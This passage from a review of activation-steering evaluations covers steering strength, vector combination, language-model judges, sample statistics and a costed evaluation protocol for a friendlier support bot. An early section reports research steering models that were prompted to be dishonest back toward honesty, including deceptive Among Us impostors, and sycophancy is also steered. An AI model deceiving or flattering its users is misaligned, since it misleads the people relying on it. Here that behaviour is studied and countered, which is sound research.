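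Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide better evidence about free answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, and tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. One of their methods adjusts the strength for every token. If ρ is the position of the token's activations along the honesty direction and m is the boundary between dishonest and honest examples, the method adds

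2α(m − ρ) if ρ is below m, and nothing otherwise

With α = 1, a token three units on the dishonest side moves to three units on the honest side, while a token just over the boundary hardly moves. Tokens already on the honest side don't change.

Herbster and colleagues tried three steering methods. In single answers from the Llama model, all three raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 and compassion to between about 71 and 78. Over ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, however, answers steered with a fixed strength gradually lost coherence. Answers from the other two methods, which corrected only some tokens, stayed coherent and were less repetitive.

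One of their tests used game results instead of a judge's opinion. In a version of the game Among Us, models playing impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 80% with the token-by-token method above and to 95% with a related one. Steering therefore changed what happened over a long interaction, but the win rate alone does not prove that the impostors became more honest, because impostors that played worse would also lose more often.

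### Too much strength and too many vectors

A useful steering strength can be close to a harmful one. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 models and scored them with classifiers and word lists. For news summaries by a one-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting the model for an optimistic summary gave 0.27.

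Above strength 2, the summaries got substantially worse in every model. The models first invented facts that fitted the requested attribute, and at still higher strengths repeated words associated with it. A sentiment classifier would probably count a summary full of invented good news as a success. Larger models tolerated more steering. Combining a weak vector with a prompt gave strong control with less damage to the summaries. On Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as 1.5 without one.

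Steering strengths from different studies can't be compared directly because the vectors have different lengths. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards long-term thinking. In a forced choice, a strength of 50 multiplied the odds of the long-term option by 3.4. At a strength of 60, output quality declined.

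Averages can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on 36 two-choice datasets and found that the effect of steering varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated. Braun argues that steering is unreliable when a behaviour does not correspond to a single straight direction in the network, because no one vector can then represent it well.

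In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bullet points, formal tone and capitals for emphasis worked well on both models, while rhyme and screenplay format worked poorly. Many vectors that worked on short general questions were much weaker when the model had to write an email or a summary. Subbiah and colleagues used different judges and scales for the two kinds of task, so some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring.

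Combining two vectors lowered the average score for each preference by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the method. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested preferences. Geometry explains part of this. If n vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, adding them at strength α gives a combined vector of length α√n, so four vectors disturb the model twice as much as one. Averaging them instead gives each vector a strength of only α/n, a quarter of the original for four vectors, and reduces the combined length to α/√n. This fits Subbiah and colleagues' observation that averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent, but the preferences became weaker as they added more vectors.

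### What language-model judges add

Training an attribute classifier requires labelled examples, and few datasets have labels for an attribute like "writes like an old radio broadcast". A language-model judge needs only a description of the attribute. It can also read the user's request and assess whether the answer is relevant, which sentiment and toxicity classifiers do not do.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use both advantages. They took 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

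3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe. A fluent history of the bridge would get 2, 0 and 2, for an overall score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. A recipe that mentioned the bridge but read awkwardly might get 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half, so a lucky choice of strength could not inflate the score.

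Prompting scored highest in AxBench, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders, which find candidate steering directions without labelled examples, did poorly. This may have more to do with how Wu and colleagues picked the directions than with the directions themselves. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the directions with supervision and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning.

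The AxBench score does not include factual accuracy. An answer with invented facts could still get full marks if it was fluent, relevant and included the concept. Braun and colleagues found that strong steering produces invented facts.

Steering can also make judges' mistakes more likely. Hundia and colleagues added their fluency filter because a judge may score nonsense as hallucination. For behaviours that have an opposite, they also replaced an earlier 0 to 10 scale with one from −5 to 5, so that a neutral answer would not look partly successful.

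### How researchers checked the scores

The studies differ in what they scored, how they limited the strength and how they checked the results:

| Study | Material scored for the behaviour | Limit on strength | Scored by | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Free answers | Loss of at most three points on three benchmarks | GPT-5.6 Sol | No comparison with people |
| Hundia and colleagues | Free answers | At least 29 of 32 answers fluent | GPT-4o-mini | Informal reading of examples |
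| Herbster and colleagues | Free answers and conversations | At least 90% of normal coherence | GPT-oss-120B | Other automatic measures |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Probabilities of two responses | Fixed range, up to 1.5 | No judge | Not applicable |
| Braun and colleagues | Summaries | Fixed range, up to 5 | Classifiers and word lists | Comparison with language-model judges |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Emails and summaries | Average coherence of at least 75 out of 100 | GPT-4o | Human checks in earlier studies |

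Checks from earlier studies do not always cover a new use. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Earlier researchers had compared its scoring method with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but agreement on those traits is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a good simile.

The persona ratings by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, where judge and researcher matched on 64% of replies and came within one point on 94%, show how large ordinary disagreement can be. If the remaining 6% were off by two points, the typical disagreement was

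√(0.30 · 1² + 0.06 · 2²) ≈ 0.73 points

Random errors of this size largely cancel over many answers. They would add only about 0.08 points of uncertainty to the average of 90 answers, far too little to explain Raj's sycophancy result.

Scoring errors that depend on the steering do not cancel out. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly confused answers 0.2 points too high for hallucination, that error alone would produce nearly all of the rise Raj found in both steering directions, even if the answers contained no more false claims. Ruling this out would require separate human labels for the steered and unsteered answers, just as correcting a classifier's count requires labels for each system.

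Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, compared a model judge with human raters on steered text. They steered LLaVA-Next, a model that describes images, to describe a picture of one thing as if it showed another. GPT-4o-mini scored the descriptions for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target. Human raters chose the more grammatical of two descriptions and, in a separate task, the best of four labels for a description. Both sets of choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores. Hundia and colleagues used the same judge, but it is easier to tell whether a description is about pizza than whether an answer is sycophantic or contains an invented fact.

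## What a convincing evaluation of control would require

None of the studies of steering on free-form answers combines realistic prompts, strong baselines, long conversations and human labels for each system. A hypothetical example shows what combining them would involve. A company uses an open-weight chat model to answer customers' messages and wants to add a steering vector that makes the replies friendlier.

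### Stating the claim

Before testing anything, the company writes down what it hopes to show:

- At least 90% of replies are friendly, according to human raters who follow a written definition.
- This holds for messages from English-speaking customers, in conversations of up to 20 turns.
- The share of replies that answer the customer correctly falls by no more than five percentage points.
- Fewer than 1% of conversations contain an insult from the bot.

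The definition has to say how specific the attribute is. In SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the steering method DiffMean scored 3.10 out of 4 on Gemma 2 9B for general personality targets, but 0.05 for the most specific ones, such as using the expression "self-authored". A vector that makes the company's bot sound friendly may therefore not make it use the company's standard greeting.

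Results can also depend on the language. SteerScope, a benchmark of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues, compared results in English with results in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting worked as well in the other four languages as in English, but a steering method called FLAS kept only 43% of its English improvement.

### Choosing the prompts

The company takes 600 opening messages from its logs, each from a different customer, and removes personal details. It uses 200 to choose settings and keeps the other 400 for the final test.

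Logs contain few examples of unusual requests. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) note that people often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. Their test samples such combinations evenly, and the rarer kind proved harder. On a scale where 0 is perfect, Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when it had to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to change them in opposite directions.

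For a friendly bot, the difficult messages come from angry customers. The company includes slightly more of them than a random draw would, then weights the results by each group's share of real messages:

| Customer's message | Share of real messages | Test messages | Friendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 200 | 192 (96%) |
| Pleased | 10% | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Angry | 30% | 150 | 105 (70%) |

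The weighted success rate is

0.6 · 96% + 0.1 · 98% + 0.3 · 70% = 88.4%

with a 95% interval from about 86% to 91%. This does not support the claim of at least 90%, although a test on neutral messages alone would have given 96%. To put the whole interval above 90%, the company would need a result of about 93%.

Prompts can also make the test too easy by hinting at the attribute. Xu and colleagues rewrote their questions to reduce such hints.

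### Many samples from few prompts

The 400 test messages come from 400 customers because repeated samples from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If N texts come from prompts with m samples each, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent texts. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if every sample from a prompt gives the same result.

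The Plug and Play experiment had 15 openings with six sentiment texts each. If ρ was 0.3, the design effect was 2.5, and the 90 texts gave only as much information as 36 independent ones. The 95% interval around full PPLM's success rate of 73.7% then widens from about ±9 points to about ±14. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value may be lower. Each opening supplied three positive and three negative texts, and an opening that makes one sentiment easier to produce probably makes the other harder.

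Generating more samples from the same openings soon stops helping. If the correlation between texts from the same opening is 0.3, then 100 texts from each of 15 openings, as in the LaPA² study, give about as much information as 49 independent texts. Even an unlimited number of samples would raise that only to 50 (15/0.3). Generating one text from each of 1,500 different prompts takes about as much compute and would give 1,500 independent texts.

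The formula applies to conclusions about untested prompts. It assumes that the tested prompts were sampled at random, so it cannot correct for bias if researchers picked 15 unusually easy ones.

### Choosing the baselines

The company compares four versions of its bot: one with no control, one with a plain instruction to be friendly, one that writes four replies and sends the friendliest, and one with the steering vector.

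A model often shows some of the target attribute before any control is applied. On SteerEval's general sentiment targets, Gemma 2 9B scored 1.61 out of 4 without control. A steering method based on principal component analysis scored 2.01, only 0.40 higher, so its raw score overstates its effect.

The instruction needs as much care as the vector. SteerScope includes a fixed instruction, which tells the model to mention the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and tailored instructions, which a language model wrote for each concept. In the English part of the language comparison, the fixed instruction raised the concept score by 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, the tailored ones raised it by 0.96, and a steering method called HyperSteer raised it by 0.79. A researcher who tested only the fixed instruction would wrongly conclude that HyperSteer works slightly better than instructions. The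 company should let someone revise its instruction on the same 200 messages that it uses to tune the vector.

Choosing the best of several replies can make up for a weaker model. In Chang and colleagues' test, the best of four replies from Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single reply from GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of replies lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon require many more replies. Chang and colleagues also selected replies with the same measure they used for scoring, which biases the results in favour of selection. The company instead uses a language-model judge to select replies and people to score them.

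### Success and side effects at each strength

On the 200 tuning messages, the company tries several steering strengths:

| Strength | Friendly replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 84% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 76% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% |

The company picks a strength of 1, the friendliest setting that loses no more than five points of accuracy, and does not change it again. It still reports final test results for the other strengths, because another company might accept a different loss of accuracy.

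Reporting results at a single quality threshold can hide how much they depend on it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports, for each emotion, the strongest effect among settings that score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and relevance. Raising that threshold from 75 to 90 lowers the reported percentage increase by 94 points for CAA and by 64 points for the paper's own method. The increase for another method, SEA, does not fall, but its effect was weak to begin with.

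A strict limit on side effects also requires a large sample. If steering changes whether the answer is right on a share c of n questions, the 95% interval for a small change in accuracy is roughly

± 1.96 · √(c/n)

For the company, with c at 10% and n at 400, this is about three points, so the company can rule out a loss of more than five points only if the measured loss is two points or less.

The same calculation helps to explain a result by Raj. With a limit of one percentage point, Raj's procedure chose no steering for 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Of the other 24 settings, 23 changed the behaviour on new questions, but only nine stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. Raj acknowledges that some of the 15 failures may be noise. A setting passed only if its whole 95% interval stayed within the limit on each of three benchmarks. If steering changed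 the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, the interval would extend 1.1 points on each side of the estimate, and a method that did no harm would fail more often than not.

SteerScope has the most complete strength curves, with up to 14 settings per method and 11 measures of side effects. Yang and colleagues convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the losses. At its best overall setting on Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12. Such an average can hide complete failure on one measure. If the other ten don't change, the average loss is 0.09, about the same as if every measure had fallen by 0.09.

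Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to check whether their result in favour of prompting depended on weighting the measures equally. When the weights were drawn evenly from all possible combinations, in more than 99.8% of cases no other method beat tailored prompting on both success and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A company that cares about only one or two side effects should therefore look at those separately.

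### Too little change and the wrong change

Chang and colleagues measure success and side effects on the same scale. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treat the four scores as a point. A rewrite request specifies a move from the text's current point to a target, and the error is the distance between the target and the result.

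Suppose that a user wants the difficulty to rise by 0.4 and the formality to stay the same. The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The error is

√(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

The model moved 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Its total movement has length 0.5, and the component at right angles to the request has length 0.4, so its side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

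Chang and colleagues gave models 64 texts, with 32 requests for each text. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random changes, and a median side-effect score of 0.72. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model usually made it more formal too. Some users would not mind that, so researchers who claim control should specify which side effects matter.

An evaluation needs to measure both parts of the error, miscalibration and side effects. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, Llama 3.1 8B copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but shows no control. Training the model only to avoid side effects lowered its side-effect score from 0.147 to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.99 to 1.46. Training it on the full error cut that error from 0.30 to 0.12 but slightly increased side effects.

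### Later turns

The company continues each of the 400 conversations to 20 turns, with a language model playing the customer. It scores the replies at turns 1, 5, 10 and 20 and counts how many were cut off by the length limit.

Herbster and colleagues used simulated users in a similar way, and they note that nearly all evaluations of steering use single prompts. In 40 ten-turn conversations the user was in emotional distress, and in 20 five-turn conversations it asked the model about a different part of a concealed failure each time. They also measured repetition, using the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had appeared before. Both measures tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, so a steered model should be compared with an unsteered one at the same turn.

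Simulated customers may be more patient or articulate than real ones. A few dozen real conversations, with staff reading each reply before it goes out, would show whether the simulation misses something important.

### Human labels for each system

Two raters label 400 first replies and 200 replies from turn 20 for each of the four versions, 2,400 replies in total, without knowing which version wrote each one. They note whether each reply is friendly and whether it answers the customer correctly.

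At turn 20, a success rate of 90% on 200 labels has an interval of about ±4.2 points. An automatic judge can rate the 200 unlabeled replies, and a Bayesian correction can combine its ratings with the labels. If the judge were as accurate as GPT-5 was on Llama 2's short stories, its ratings would add about as much information as 67 more labels and narrow the interval to ±3.6 points. The judge that selects replies for the best-of-four version should not also score them.

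### Rare failures

Suppose that none of the conversations contains an insult. The true rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has a chance p of containing one, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 conversations without an insult, a rate of about 1% is still plausible. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

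With 400 conversations, the limit is 0.75% for a random sample. The company's sample contains a smaller share of neutral messages than its logs, so if insults occurred only in neutral conversations, the limit would be 0.9%. Either figure supports the claim of less than 1%. A single insult would raise the limit to about 1.2% even for a random sample, which is too high to support the claim.

The 400 conversations contain 8,000 replies, but these do not count as 8,000 trials, because replies in the same conversation depend on each other. The rule also assumes that the company finds every insult. If a classifier caught only 80% of them, the limit would rise from 0.9% to 1.1%. For this part of the test, a staff member reads all 400 steered conversations.

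### What existing benchmarks cover

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced sentence openings with requests in ordinary language. Their benchmark, CoDI-Eval, has 9,060 instructions in six tasks: sentiment, topic, both together, length, keywords and avoiding toxicity. For each task except toxicity, they wrote 20 instructions by hand, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo expand them to 100 and rewrite those in many styles. One of the resulting instructions is "Produce some text that expresses great happiness." On a measure of variety in wording, the instructions scored 145, compared with 27 for an earlier set and 180 for a collection of real chats.

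GPT-4 succeeded on 91.6% of sentiment instructions and 93.5% of topic instructions, but on only 70.2% of those that combined the two. If success on each were independent, the combined rate would be about 86%. Combining the two attributes was therefore harder than the separate scores suggest, though classifier errors may explain part of the gap. Exact length was also difficult to control. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote at least the requested number of words 98% of the time, but exactly that number only 6% of the time. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

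CoDI-Eval varies almost nothing except the wording of the request. Most of its instructions only ask for a text with some attribute, so they contain nothing that would make the attribute harder to maintain, as an angry customer's message would. People agreed with its classifiers on 94.5% of sentiment replies, 98.5% of topic replies and 89.5% of combined ones, but this check was narrow because all 600 replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The toxicity task can't be run in its original form in 2027 because it relies on Perspective API, which will no longer be available.

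Instruction-based evaluations also leave out older methods. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) uses CoDI-Eval and omits PPLM and its successors on the grounds that they only continue a given text. That limitation probably comes more from the underlying model than from the methods, since methods that change activations or token probabilities can in principle work on a chat model too.

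In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test whether a steering setting still works once it is fixed. They choose one strength on separate data, then check whether steering changes the behaviour, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the effect holds when the prompt changes, for example through role-play, a different template, translation or encoded text. On questions about hallucination, CAA raised Llama 2 7B's score for the intended behaviour from 0.59 to 0.78, but with a role-play prompt the score reached only 0.67. Role-play lowered the scores of three other models by 0.05 or less. However, all the questions are multiple-choice.

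The benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baselines | Choice of strength | Text scored for control | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDI-Eval (Chen and colleagues) | 9,060 instructions | Compares models, not methods | Not applicable | Up to 300 tokens | Classifiers and rules |
| Chang and colleagues | 64 texts with 32 requests each | Several prompts, best of up to 128 | Not applicable | One rewritten text | Rules |
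| SteerEval (Xu and colleagues) | 30 questions per target | No control, two kinds of prompt | Best on separate questions | One reply | GPT-4.1 mini |
| FaithSteer-BENCH (Ding and colleagues) | Normal and altered questions | No control | Fixed on separate data | A choice of answer | Answer key |
| SteerScope (Yang and colleagues) | Ten instructions per concept | No control, two kinds of prompt, finetuning | Reports all strengths | Up to 128 tokens | GPT-4o mini |

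Each of the five covers something the others lack, but none goes beyond a single reply. Chang and colleagues avoid judge errors by using rules, which work for length or reading difficulty but not for friendliness. Yang and colleagues rely on AxBench's earlier check of their judge, in which five people each rated 30 texts. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge agreed with people as well as one could expect on those texts, but that level of agreement leaves plenty of room for errors that differ between methods.

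### The case for short tests

Short tests are the right tool while developers are trying many versions of a method and don't yet have one worth a full evaluation. Chen and colleagues describe most of CoDI-Eval's scoring as free and fast, with only the toxicity task taking a few hours.

Short tests are also useful for comparing variants of a method. If a developer runs two versions on the same 1,500 prompts and their results differ on 6% of them, the confidence interval for the difference extends only about 1.2 percentage points on each side. The difficulty of the prompts affects both versions equally, and so do many of the judge's errors if the versions produce similar text. The comparison is less reliable for very different methods, because their texts may lead the judge to make different errors.

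Inexpensive tests make thorough control experiments possible. For 109 steering settings, Raj compared the real vector with up to 60 artificial ones. Some were random vectors of the same length, some were computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and some were random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector did. Unlike the real vectors, all three kinds had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that a vector's direction matters. This took more than 6,000 comparisons, and few research groups could afford to run that many with long conversations and human raters.

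Failing a short test is usually more informative than passing one. Suppose that half of all new methods work in open-ended use, that 95% of those pass a short test, and that 60% of the rest pass it too. A pass then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30) ≈ 61%

and a failure lowers it to

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20) ≈ 11%

The percentages are invented, but the imbalance occurs whenever good methods pass the test easily and bad ones pass without much difficulty. A faulty set-up can still cause a failure, so a score at chance level is a reason to check the settings before rejecting the method.

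### What the fuller protocol costs

At assumed prices, the company's test costs about $4,800, not counting the time of the people who design it:

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the models read | 150 million tokens | $1 per million | $150 |
| Text that the models write | 16 million tokens | $5 per million | $80 |
| Labels | 2,400 replies, two raters, 1.5 minutes each | $30 an hour | $3,600 |
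| Search for insults | 400 conversations, 5 minutes each | $30 an hour | $1,000 |

The models process far more text than they generate because they reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. By comparison, generating 1,500 continuations of 50 tokens costs less than a dollar. Human work makes up about 95% of the total cost, so longer texts and more turns add little to it unless people have to read them.

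A team with a few hundred dollars can still run the parts of the evaluation that expose the largest errors. It costs nothing extra to use different prompts instead of repeated samples, or to include angry messages. After no control, the most useful baseline is a plain instruction, because most developers would use that instead. For about $200, the team could label 100 late replies from the steered model and 100 from the instructed one, with a second rater checking a quarter of them.

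This smaller test would detect only differences of about ten points or more between the two versions. It could omit the labels for first replies and, unless the method itself selects among several outputs, the best-of-four baseline. It would also have to drop the claim about insults, because a rate of 3% is still plausible after 100 conversations without one.
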